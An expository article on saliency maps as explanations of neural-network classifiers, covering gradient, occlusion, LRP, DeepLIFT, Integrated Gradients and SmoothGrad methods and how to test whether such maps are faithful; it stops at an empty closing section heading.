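# Saliency maps as explanations of neural networks, and how to test whether they are faithful

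## What a saliency map is and what makes one faithful

A saliency map is a heatmap over a machine-learning model's input that shows which parts mattered to the model's output. If a model labels a photograph "dog", the map gives each pixel a score, and the pixels with the highest scores appear brightest. An attribution method computes these scores from the model and the input. Researchers developed the main ideas on image classifiers and later applied them to text models and game-playing programs. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists synonyms including "pixel attribution map", "sensitivity map" and "feature relevance".

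People use saliency maps because a neural network outputs an answer without an explanation. But a map can look sensible and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and a viewer cannot tell this directly from the picture.

### Classifiers, class scores and gradients

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side, a common size in the 2010s, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so 150,528 in all. The classifier returns one number for each class it knows, called the class score or logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

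$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The division makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "dog" can rise because the "dog" score went up or because the "cat" score went down.

Early work on saliency maps mostly used convolutional networks as classifiers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across the image, and each filter responds strongly wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 filters in its first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels. Every response then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest response in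 each small neighbourhood. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to the output of the layer before it. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second layer responds to corners and edges, and the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs. The top layers combine these features into class scores.

Such a network has millions of weights, and nobody can read the reason for a decision off them. With a linear model one can. Suppose an image has only three pixels and the "dog" score is $4x_1 - x_2 + 0x_3$. Raising the first pixel by one raises the score by four, raising the second lowers it by one, and the third does nothing. The weights are the explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from this case, writing the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ as

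$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

where $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_c$ is a constant.

The gradient carries the idea over to deep networks. It is the list of rates at which the class score changes as each pixel changes slightly. For a linear model the gradient is simply the weights, the same for every image. For a deep network it differs from image to image, but close to any one image $I_0$ it does the job that the weights did:

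$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gets all 150,528 rates in a single backward pass. But the approximation is good only for small changes. A network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling behaves exactly like a linear model until some unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. Blacking out a dog's head switches many units, so the gradient may predict the effect poorly.

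### The older sense of the term

The term "saliency map" was first used in the study of vision, where it still has a different meaning. Koch and Ullman (1984), in *Selecting One Among the Many*, asked how a brain might decide where to attend next. A revised version appeared in 1985 as *Shifts in selective visual attention*. In their proposal, separate maps register simple properties of a scene, such as colour, orientation and movement, and the saliency map combines them into one measure of how conspicuous each location is. A red blob is much more conspicuous among green blobs than among other red ones. A winner-take-all network selects the highest point on the saliency map, and attention goes there. Inhibiting that point then moves attention to the next highest. Itti and Koch (2001) credit this as the first explicit and neurally plausible computational architecture for controlling visual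 attention.

Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) turned the proposal into a working program in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. The program makes copies of a photograph at nine scales and subtracts coarse copies from fine ones to pick out places that differ from their surroundings. This gives 42 feature maps: six for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation. These maps are hand-designed measures of contrast and don't use learned filters. The program boosts maps with a few strong peaks, damps those with many similar ones, and averages the results. On natural photographs and paintings, most of the locations it selected were faces, flags, people, buildings or vehicles.

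*Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) still uses the 1998 model as one predictor of human eye fixations, alongside DeepGaze, a neural network trained on recorded fixations. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) uses a later version of DeepGaze as its reference for how much of the variation in fixations a good model can capture. Because these maps predict where people look, researchers can check them with an eye tracker. They have no equivalent instrument for checking a map that explains a classifier.

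### From brain scans to single decisions

The explanatory sense of saliency has a separate origin, in the engineering of small networks. Le Cun, Denker and Solla's paper on pruning, *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the training objective when that parameter is deleted. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) applied the idea to inputs, defining an input's saliency as the change in the network's error on the training data when that input is removed.

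They trained a network on 64 PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity, from eight people making eye movements at different rates. The network learned to predict the rate from the scan. Following the definition exactly would have meant removing each of 34,863 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) in turn and retraining the network every time. They skipped the retraining and estimated the change in loss with a Taylor expansion. The resulting map highlighted the visual cortex. A second network, trained to distinguish a finger-movement task from rest, gave a map centred on the primary sensory-motor cortex.

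Mørch and colleagues checked their map in two ways. First, they computed the change in the cost function from removing each voxel, still without retraining, and found the map's estimates almost identical to it. This tests the map against the network itself. Second, they compared the map with what neuroscientists already knew about the tasks, which tests the network and the map together. If the map had highlighted an unrelated region, they couldn't have told whether the map was wrong or the network had learned to rely on that region.

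These maps described a whole trained network, with one map for all the scans. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, wanted an explanation for each case. Theirs is the gradient of the class probability at the data point in question:

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

A positive entry means that increasing that feature would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect. An example with irises shows why one explanation per model isn't enough. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species, one with smaller petals and one with larger petals. Averaging the effect of petal size over all the flowers would hide how it distinguishes each of those species from *versicolor*.

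Baehrens and colleagues also produced something close to a modern saliency map. For a classifier separating handwritten twos from eights on a 16 by 16 grid, they drew the gradient as an image, and it showed which strokes one would have to add to a two to make it an eight. The classifier was a support vector machine, which gives no probabilities, so they fitted a second model to imitate it and took that model's gradient. The two models disagreed on only 2% of the test digits. But classifiers can assign the same labels for different reasons, and this method gives identical explanations for any two classifiers that label everything alike.

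Their most serious test was on chemistry. A model used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations, and they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and five known to counteract toxicity had a mean rank of 138. Explanations of individual predictions also matched an exception that chemists had established in 1983. Epoxides raised the predicted risk in most molecules but hardly at all in steroids. This is good evidence that the model had learned real chemistry and that the gradients reflected it. The tenth toxic substructure ranked 81st, which Baehrens and colleagues attributed, probably correctly, to too few examples in the training data. But as with the brain scans, when a map disagrees with expert knowledge, either the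 model or the map could be wrong.

They also acknowledged that when the class probability is at its peak, the gradient is zero for every feature, including the features that produced the peak. Second derivatives can recover the relevant direction at a peak, but they are also zero where the probability is flat over a whole region.

### The two procedures of 2013

Convolutional networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and a year later two groups published the procedures that most later saliency methods are based on.

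Simonyan and colleagues, who cite Baehrens and colleagues as a precedent, applied the gradient to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their recipe is short:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, normally the one with the highest score.
2. Backpropagate from that class score to the image, which gives three gradient values per pixel, one for each colour channel.
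3. Drop the signs and keep the largest of the three.

The map's value at row $i$ and column $j$ is therefore $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colour channels. They differentiated the class score rather than the probability. For a related technique in the same paper, they had avoided the probability because it can rise when the other classes' scores fall. For the published pictures, they averaged ten maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. Because the absolute value drops the sign, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. Later gradient methods change the backward pass or average over many inputs.

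Zeiler and Fergus made their version without gradients, using a method called occlusion. They covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this across the whole image. The heatmap shows how that probability changes with the square's position, and the places where the probability falls furthest mattered most. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels instead of grey, so using occlusion already meant choosing what replaces the missing content. Occlusion is also slow, because moving the square in eight-pixel steps across a 224-pixel image takes around 780 runs of the network, while the gradient takes one backward pass.

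A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while occlusion measures the effect of wiping out a region, so the two can easily disagree. If a network gives "dog" a probability so close to 1 that small changes to the image barely move it, the gradient of that probability is near zero everywhere, but covering the face with a grey square may still change the answer.

Zeiler and Fergus gave three example images. In the first, a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden but the ball was visible. In the second, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In the third, the strongest feature map responded to human faces, but the output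 depended on a dog. The parts of an image that activate some part of a network can therefore differ from those that determine its answer. Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to check another visualisation in the same paper, the deconvolutional network, which projects a feature map's activity back onto the pixels. When the square covered the region highlighted by the projection, the feature map's activity dropped.

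### From finding objects to auditing decisions

Simonyan and colleagues tested the first gradient maps by using them to find objects. They reasoned that the most influential pixels should lie on the object, and entered their maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, and passed both to a standard segmentation algorithm. They then drew a box around the largest connected region it returned, and repeated this for the network's five best guesses at the class.

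The top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. An image counts as an error unless one of the five guesses has both the right name and a box that overlaps the true one well enough, so some of the errors came from the classifier rather than the map. The result was still impressive for its time, because the network had trained only on image labels, while the winner had trained on boxes that people had drawn. It also beat the group's own 2012 entry, which had trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0%.

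The number is weaker evidence about explanation than it looks. A map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so the segmentation algorithm spread the highlighted area outwards to pixels of similar colour. A map that marked a dog's nose could therefore end up with a perfect box. A more serious problem is that the contest rewards maps for marking the object whether or not the network used it. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map highlights the water, produces the wrong box and counts as a failure.

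Zeiler and Fergus had meanwhile come much closer to auditing the model by asking whether it identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context. They concluded that it was locating the objects, but they showed only three photographs, which is little evidence for such a broad conclusion. Still, occlusion could have shown the opposite, because it measures the classifier's response and doesn't assume where the object is.

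The two uses were easy to confuse. When a map usually highlights the dog, it is easy to assume that it shows where the network found its evidence for "dog", and then to read it as the reason for the answer. Few people checked whether that inference was justified. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, identifies a major limitation of visualisation methods: their own authors typically interpret the results by visual inspection.

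Birchfield (2026), *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of course notes written largely by an AI model and published with runnable code, presents gradient maps as a way to audit models for reliance on spurious features. These are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task, such as a photographer's watermark. The notes use a small network that tells cats from cars. In its training set, every car image and no cat image has a white 5 by 5 pixel marker in the top-left corner. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on images without it. On the marked images, the brightest point of the gradient map fell inside the marker 96% of the time, compared with 0% for a second network trained without the marker.

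### Faithful and plausible

The drop from 98.0% to 63.0% in that experiment shows, without any map, that the network depended on the corner. A map that peaks there is therefore correct, even though a person who saw a bright spot in the empty top-left corner of a car photograph would probably conclude that the map was broken.

A saliency map is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on language models, that researchers kept conflating the two and that doing so was dangerous. They defined faithfulness slightly more broadly, as accuracy about the model's reasoning process. The narrower definition suits heatmaps better because they can't show a process, only which parts of the input mattered and roughly how much.

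A saliency map can be plausible without being faithful. The program that Itti and colleagues built in 1998 produces maps that highlight faces, people and vehicles. Most people would accept its map of a photograph as an explanation of why a modern classifier labelled that photograph "car", even though the map contains no information about the classifier. An attribution method can fail in the same way if it tends to outline whatever animal is in the picture, regardless of what the network used. Some methods produce neat, edge-like maps even for untrained networks.

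Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with none, because the decision now rests on reasons that played no part in the prediction. An explanation can also be useful and still be false. They imagine a text classifier with a rigged heatmap, which highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions with the heatmap than without it, even though every individual heatmap would be false.

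They draw two rules from this for testing faithfulness. The first is that people's opinions of an explanation shouldn't count, since someone who knew what the model had done wouldn't need the explanation. The second is that human-made labels of the right answer shouldn't count either, because an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. Under the second rule, the 2013 localisation contest did not test faithfulness, because its boxes record where people saw the object. The planted marker meets both rules, because its designer placed the evidence and so knew where it was, and the accuracy figures confirmed that the network used it.

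Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests of faithfulness then in use, though they didn't necessarily endorse them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Baehrens and colleagues needed this assumption when they explained one classifier through an imitation of it. It is doubtful, because one network could tell cows from camels by their shape and another by the grass or sand around them, and their answers would mostly match on ordinary photographs. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar, so a map shouldn't change much when neither the image nor the output does. The third, which underlies heatmaps in particular, is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes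 independently. If so, one can test a map by erasing the highlighted parts and seeing whether the output changes. But the parts often don't contribute independently. If either of two eyes is enough for a network to recognise a face, covering just one doesn't change the output, and the test wrongly indicates that neither eye mattered.

All three are better at showing that a method is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful, because one failure can refute a method that has passed any number of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fall short of perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough on the sentiment of film reviews but useless on question answering, or trustworthy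 for one of a model's decisions but not for the next.

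## Computing a map from gradients

A function of two inputs is enough to defeat both procedures of 2013:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

It gives the full score as soon as one input reaches 1, like the network that needs only one of two eyes. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and the sum of the inputs is so far past the ceiling that a small change to either has no effect, so the gradient is (0, 0). Occlusion fails too, because covering one input leaves the other and the output stays at 1. But covering both takes the output to 0, so the inputs do matter together.

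This problem is known as saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) represents the function as a network with one hidden ReLU, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and an output $f = 1 - h$. At (1, 1) the ReLU receives −1, outputs 0 and blocks the gradient. Most later gradient methods were designed to fix either saturation or the speckled look of raw gradient maps, though some fixed neither.

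### Rewriting the backward pass

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network runs the classifier's operations in reverse. It starts from one activation in a high layer and sets the rest of that layer to zero. It replaces each convolution with one that uses the flipped filter. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so the method records the position of each maximum during the forward pass, in variables called switches, and puts the values back in those positions during the reverse pass.

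Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this is nearly the gradient. Backpropagation also uses flipped filters and also routes the signal to the position of each maximum. The two procedures differ only at the ReLUs. Write $z$ for the number a ReLU received in the forward pass, $R$ for the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The signal passed down is then

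$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:} \quad & \mathbf{1}[z>0]\; R\\
\text{deconvolutional network:} \quad & \mathbf{1}[R>0]\; R\\
\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad & \mathbf{1}[z>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R>0]\; R
\end{aligned}
$$

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Their classifier had no pooling layers, and so no switches, and the deconvolutional network gave no recognisable images for its higher layers. Applying both conditions at once fixed this. As a check, they added max pooling to the trained network to provide switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvolutional network failed completely without them.

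Both methods produce very sharp images, but neither computes the gradient of any function, and both discard negative signals. In the two-input example, the signal that reaches the hidden ReLU is −1, because $h$ lowers the output. Both methods discard it and return (0, 0) at every input, even at (0.3, 0.3), where nothing has saturated and the true gradient is (1, 1). In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found guided backpropagation the sharpest of four methods on many photographs but prone to fail on uniform backgrounds. It also seemed the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same picture.

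### Sharing out the score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, asked how much of the score each pixel had contributed, rather than how the score would respond to a change. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the whole score at the output and passes it down so that the total, called relevance, stays the same at every layer:

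$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Conservation doesn't determine the map. Bach and colleagues gave a rule that conserves relevance perfectly and yet gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so that no pixel could ever count as evidence against it. Their basic rule instead divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input fed into it. If input $i$ has activation $x_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ into neuron $j$, with bias $b_j$, then

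$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The bias also receives a share, so relevance is only approximately conserved among the inputs.

Suppose a neuron without a bias has relevance 2 and its two inputs fed in 3 and −1. They receive 3 and −1. If they had fed in 3 and −2.99, the denominator would be 0.01 and they would receive 600 and −598. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the denominator's own sign, and this constant absorbs some of the relevance. The αβ-rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately:

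$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs that contributed 3 and −1 receive 4 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, they receive 2 and 0. Later papers often subtract the β term and require α − β = 1, so the sign of β can differ between implementations. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that maps made with α = 1 and β = 0 can lose almost all information about the model's later layers because this setting drops negative evidence.

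On the two-input example the basic rule returns (0, 0). The output neuron has a bias of 1 and receives 0 from $h$, so the bias takes the entire score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, explains the coincidence with the gradient: if all the activations are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are, LRP reduces to gradient times input,

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

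A single backward pass and a multiplication therefore give the same map as the layer-by-layer calculation. In a linear model, the product is an input's weight times its value, which is what that input adds to the score. In a deep network, it is a first-order estimate of how much the score would drop if the pixel were set to zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input has two side effects. If black is encoded as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map of a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues also warned that the multiplication copies edges from the photograph into the map, even where the gradient has no edge. The map then looks more like the object because of the photograph rather than the model.

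The product of gradient and input can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues considered a ReLU with a bias of −10. As the input rises past 10, its score jumps from 0 to slightly over 10 and the bias is assigned −10, although the output barely changes.

Their method, DeepLIFT, replaces slopes with differences. The user chooses a reference input, and the network runs on both the reference and the real input. Every neuron then has a difference from reference, and DeepLIFT divides the difference in the output among the inputs so that the shares sum to it. For a ReLU with input $u$ and output $v$, the Rescale rule uses the multiplier

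$$m = \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}$$

where backpropagation would use the slope. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule of the same form as the one for derivatives. In the example, take (0, 0) as the reference. The hidden ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, even though its slope at (1, 1) is zero. The weights before and after it are both −1, so each input contributes 0.5. This is the first of these methods to give the two inputs any credit.

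### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept true gradients but took them at many points. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input such as a black image that stands for the absence of information, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

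In practice, one fades the image in from a black baseline over $m$ equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline.

The path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α). The gradient is (1, 1) until α = 0.5, where the sum reaches 1, and (0, 0) after that. It averages 0.5 for each input, so the result is (0.5, 0.5). With (1, 0) as the baseline, the sum is at least 1 along the whole path, so the gradient is (0, 0) throughout and the result is (0, 0). Both results are correct, but they explain different changes. Starting from (0, 0), the calculation explains why the output rises from 0 to 1. The output at (1, 0) is already 1, and raising the second input doesn't change it, so there is no change to attribute to either input.

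On a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ at every point of the path, so Integrated Gradients gives $(x - x') \odot w$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives half this amount, which is a slip because the scores would then sum to only half the change in the output.

### The axioms and what they guarantee

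Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that could distinguish a bad map from a misbehaving model and from artefacts of altering the image. They found none, so they argued for their formula from axioms.

Completeness says that the scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness is useful where the output is a quantity, such as an insurance premium. But it gives only one equation for a photograph's 150,528 unknown scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that such a system has infinitely many solutions. In the two-input example, (0.5, 0.5) and (17, −16) are both complete because each pair sums to 1. A complete map also doesn't show what would happen if one input changed. In the same example, each input scores 0.5, but removing either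 one alone doesn't change the output.

Sensitivity has two parts. Part (a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The raw gradient violates this because of saturation. Completeness implies part (a), so part (a) adds no further constraint on Integrated Gradients. It also doesn't apply when several features differ, as they do between almost any photograph and a black image. Part (b) requires a score of zero for any feature the function never uses, but very few pixels have strictly no effect on a deep network.

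The linearity axiom requires that the map for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, as the natural application of the axiom. Satisfying the axiom doesn't show that the maps being combined are good.

Implementation invariance requires identical maps for two networks that give the same output on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated it with two small networks that compute the same function:

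$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network but (2, −1) for the second, because the chain rule for derivatives doesn't generally hold for finite differences. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports the same defect in LRP, though this must depend on the variant. LRP's basic rule equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so it gives (3, −1) for both. The discrepancy appears if the rule redistributes the biases' shares to the inputs.

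The axiom prevents a map from changing because of details of architecture or training that don't affect the network's outputs. This is a weak guarantee, since even an edge detector that ignores the model satisfies it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy it too. The axiom also assumes that a map should explain a network's outputs and not how it computes them, because an implementation-invariant map can't distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg's doubts about equating predictions with reasoning apply here too, but less strongly, because the two networks must agree on all inputs, not just on ordinary photographs.

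The last axiom, symmetry, requires two inputs to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and their values equal each other in both the input and the baseline. In the example with baseline (0, 0), symmetry and completeness together force the scores to be (0.5, 0.5). When the baseline is (1, 0), the two inputs have different baseline values, so the axiom doesn't apply.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over many paths, satisfies all the same axioms and can give different scores. It switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley–Shubik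 assigns half to each. Shrikumar and colleagues thought the even split was right, since both inputs are needed, and added a second rule to DeepLIFT, called RevealCancel, that produces it. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference "somewhat subjective", which seems fair because raising only the smaller input would raise the output, but setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero.

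They also had two practical objections to Shapley–Shubik. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, and the method runs the network on mixtures of image and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data. The second objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to the half-faded images that Integrated Gradients uses. Wang and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for a useful explanation, and the examples support this view.

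It is also unclear how often real networks saturate. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used several methods to choose which pixels to erase so that one digit would turn into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests saturation was rare in that network. A deeper network trained on photographs could behave differently.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

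Raw gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. The network may rely on those pixels, or the gradient may change so much between nearly identical images that its value for any one image is partly arbitrary.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed how depth can cause this. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise. The reason is that each ReLU is on for about half of all inputs, and on for both members of a typical pair only a quarter of the time. Fewer and fewer of the routes through the network are therefore active for both. The correlation between the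 gradients at two typical inputs falls as

$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

with the number of layers $L$, which is about 0.001 after ten layers. In residual networks, where each block's input is also added to its output, the correlation falls far more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with the usual normalisation.

The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, so it makes the second explanation credible but doesn't establish it for a trained classifier. Smilkov and colleagues provided some evidence from a trained network. They tracked the gradient at a single pixel while moving from a photograph to a copy with too little added noise for a person to notice. The network's answer stayed correct throughout, but the gradient varied by a large fraction of the map's largest value.

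Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the original map for class $c$ and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The same smoothing can also be applied to Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. On a sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, meaning the highlights fell on the object and not the background. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, this is evidence only of plausibility. If the scattered pixels mattered to the network, SmoothGrad would be hiding them. Smilkov and colleagues said nobody could determine in advance which explanation was right, and that the sharpening might have other causes.

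SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation. At (1, 1) in the two-input example, with σ = 0.2, the inputs of a noisy copy sum to less than 1 about once in 5,000 draws, so the gradients of fifty samples will almost always average to (0, 0).

### Choices that change the picture

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report theirs alongside the heatmap. Several of these assumptions are settings that a user may never have looked at.

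A saliency map can explain either the class score or the probability, but the class score is the better choice for comparing images. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated this with a probability computed by squashing $x_1 + x_2$ into the range from 0 to 1, with a reference of (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and DeepLIFT assigns the inputs 0.5 and 0. At (100, 100) the evidence is much stronger, but DeepLIFT assigns each input only 0.25, because the probability is still only about 0.5 above its reference value. Explaining the score before the squashing gives 50 and 0 in the first case, and 100 and 100 in the second. However, a map of the class score can highlight evidence that raises every class equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each pixel's average contribution over all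 the classes.

Whether to keep the gradient's sign, which Simonyan and colleagues dropped, depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues found the sign informative on handwritten digits, which are always white on black. On photographs they got clearer pictures without it, possibly because a ball has a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background. The sign can still carry information in photographs. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones. An absolute-value map would have shown the lesions as uniformly bright spots.

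The choice of baseline matters at least as much, as the two-input example showed. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, for the same reason as in gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline that contains no signal and on which the network's output is near zero. A low output isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. If that picture were the baseline, the map of an elephant would contain traces of the microscope. An image of random noise could also serve as the baseline, although they thought black might show edges more cleanly. Sarpong and Commey list the average of the data, samples from the training set and blurred copies of the image as other options. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the background frequencies of the four letters or the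 average over several shuffled copies of the sequence. If two reasonable baselines give different maps, publishing only one map hides the difference.

The number of steps is the one setting with a built-in check. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the method's guarantees hold in the limit of infinitely many steps. In the two-input example, five steps give each input a score of 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps bring the total to 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommended comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output and adding steps if the two don't match, which checks the arithmetic but not the choice of baseline.

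SmoothGrad has no such check. Smilkov and colleagues chose its settings by eye. They used noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, because less noise left speckle in the map and more noise blurred its structure, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. The best noise level varied from image to image. A user who adjusts the noise until the map looks right is therefore selecting for plausibility.

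Finally, the software turns the numbers into colours. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and if they set the scale, the map comes out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, this gives roughly the top 500 pixels the same brightness, however much they differ. Most software also stretches each map to fill the colour range. Adebayo and colleagues, who did this too, acknowledged that it hides completeness, since readers can no longer see what the scores sum to. Stretching also makes a map of tiny scores look as strong as a map of large ones, so two heatmaps are comparable only if they share a scale.

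## Computing a map from feature maps or masked images

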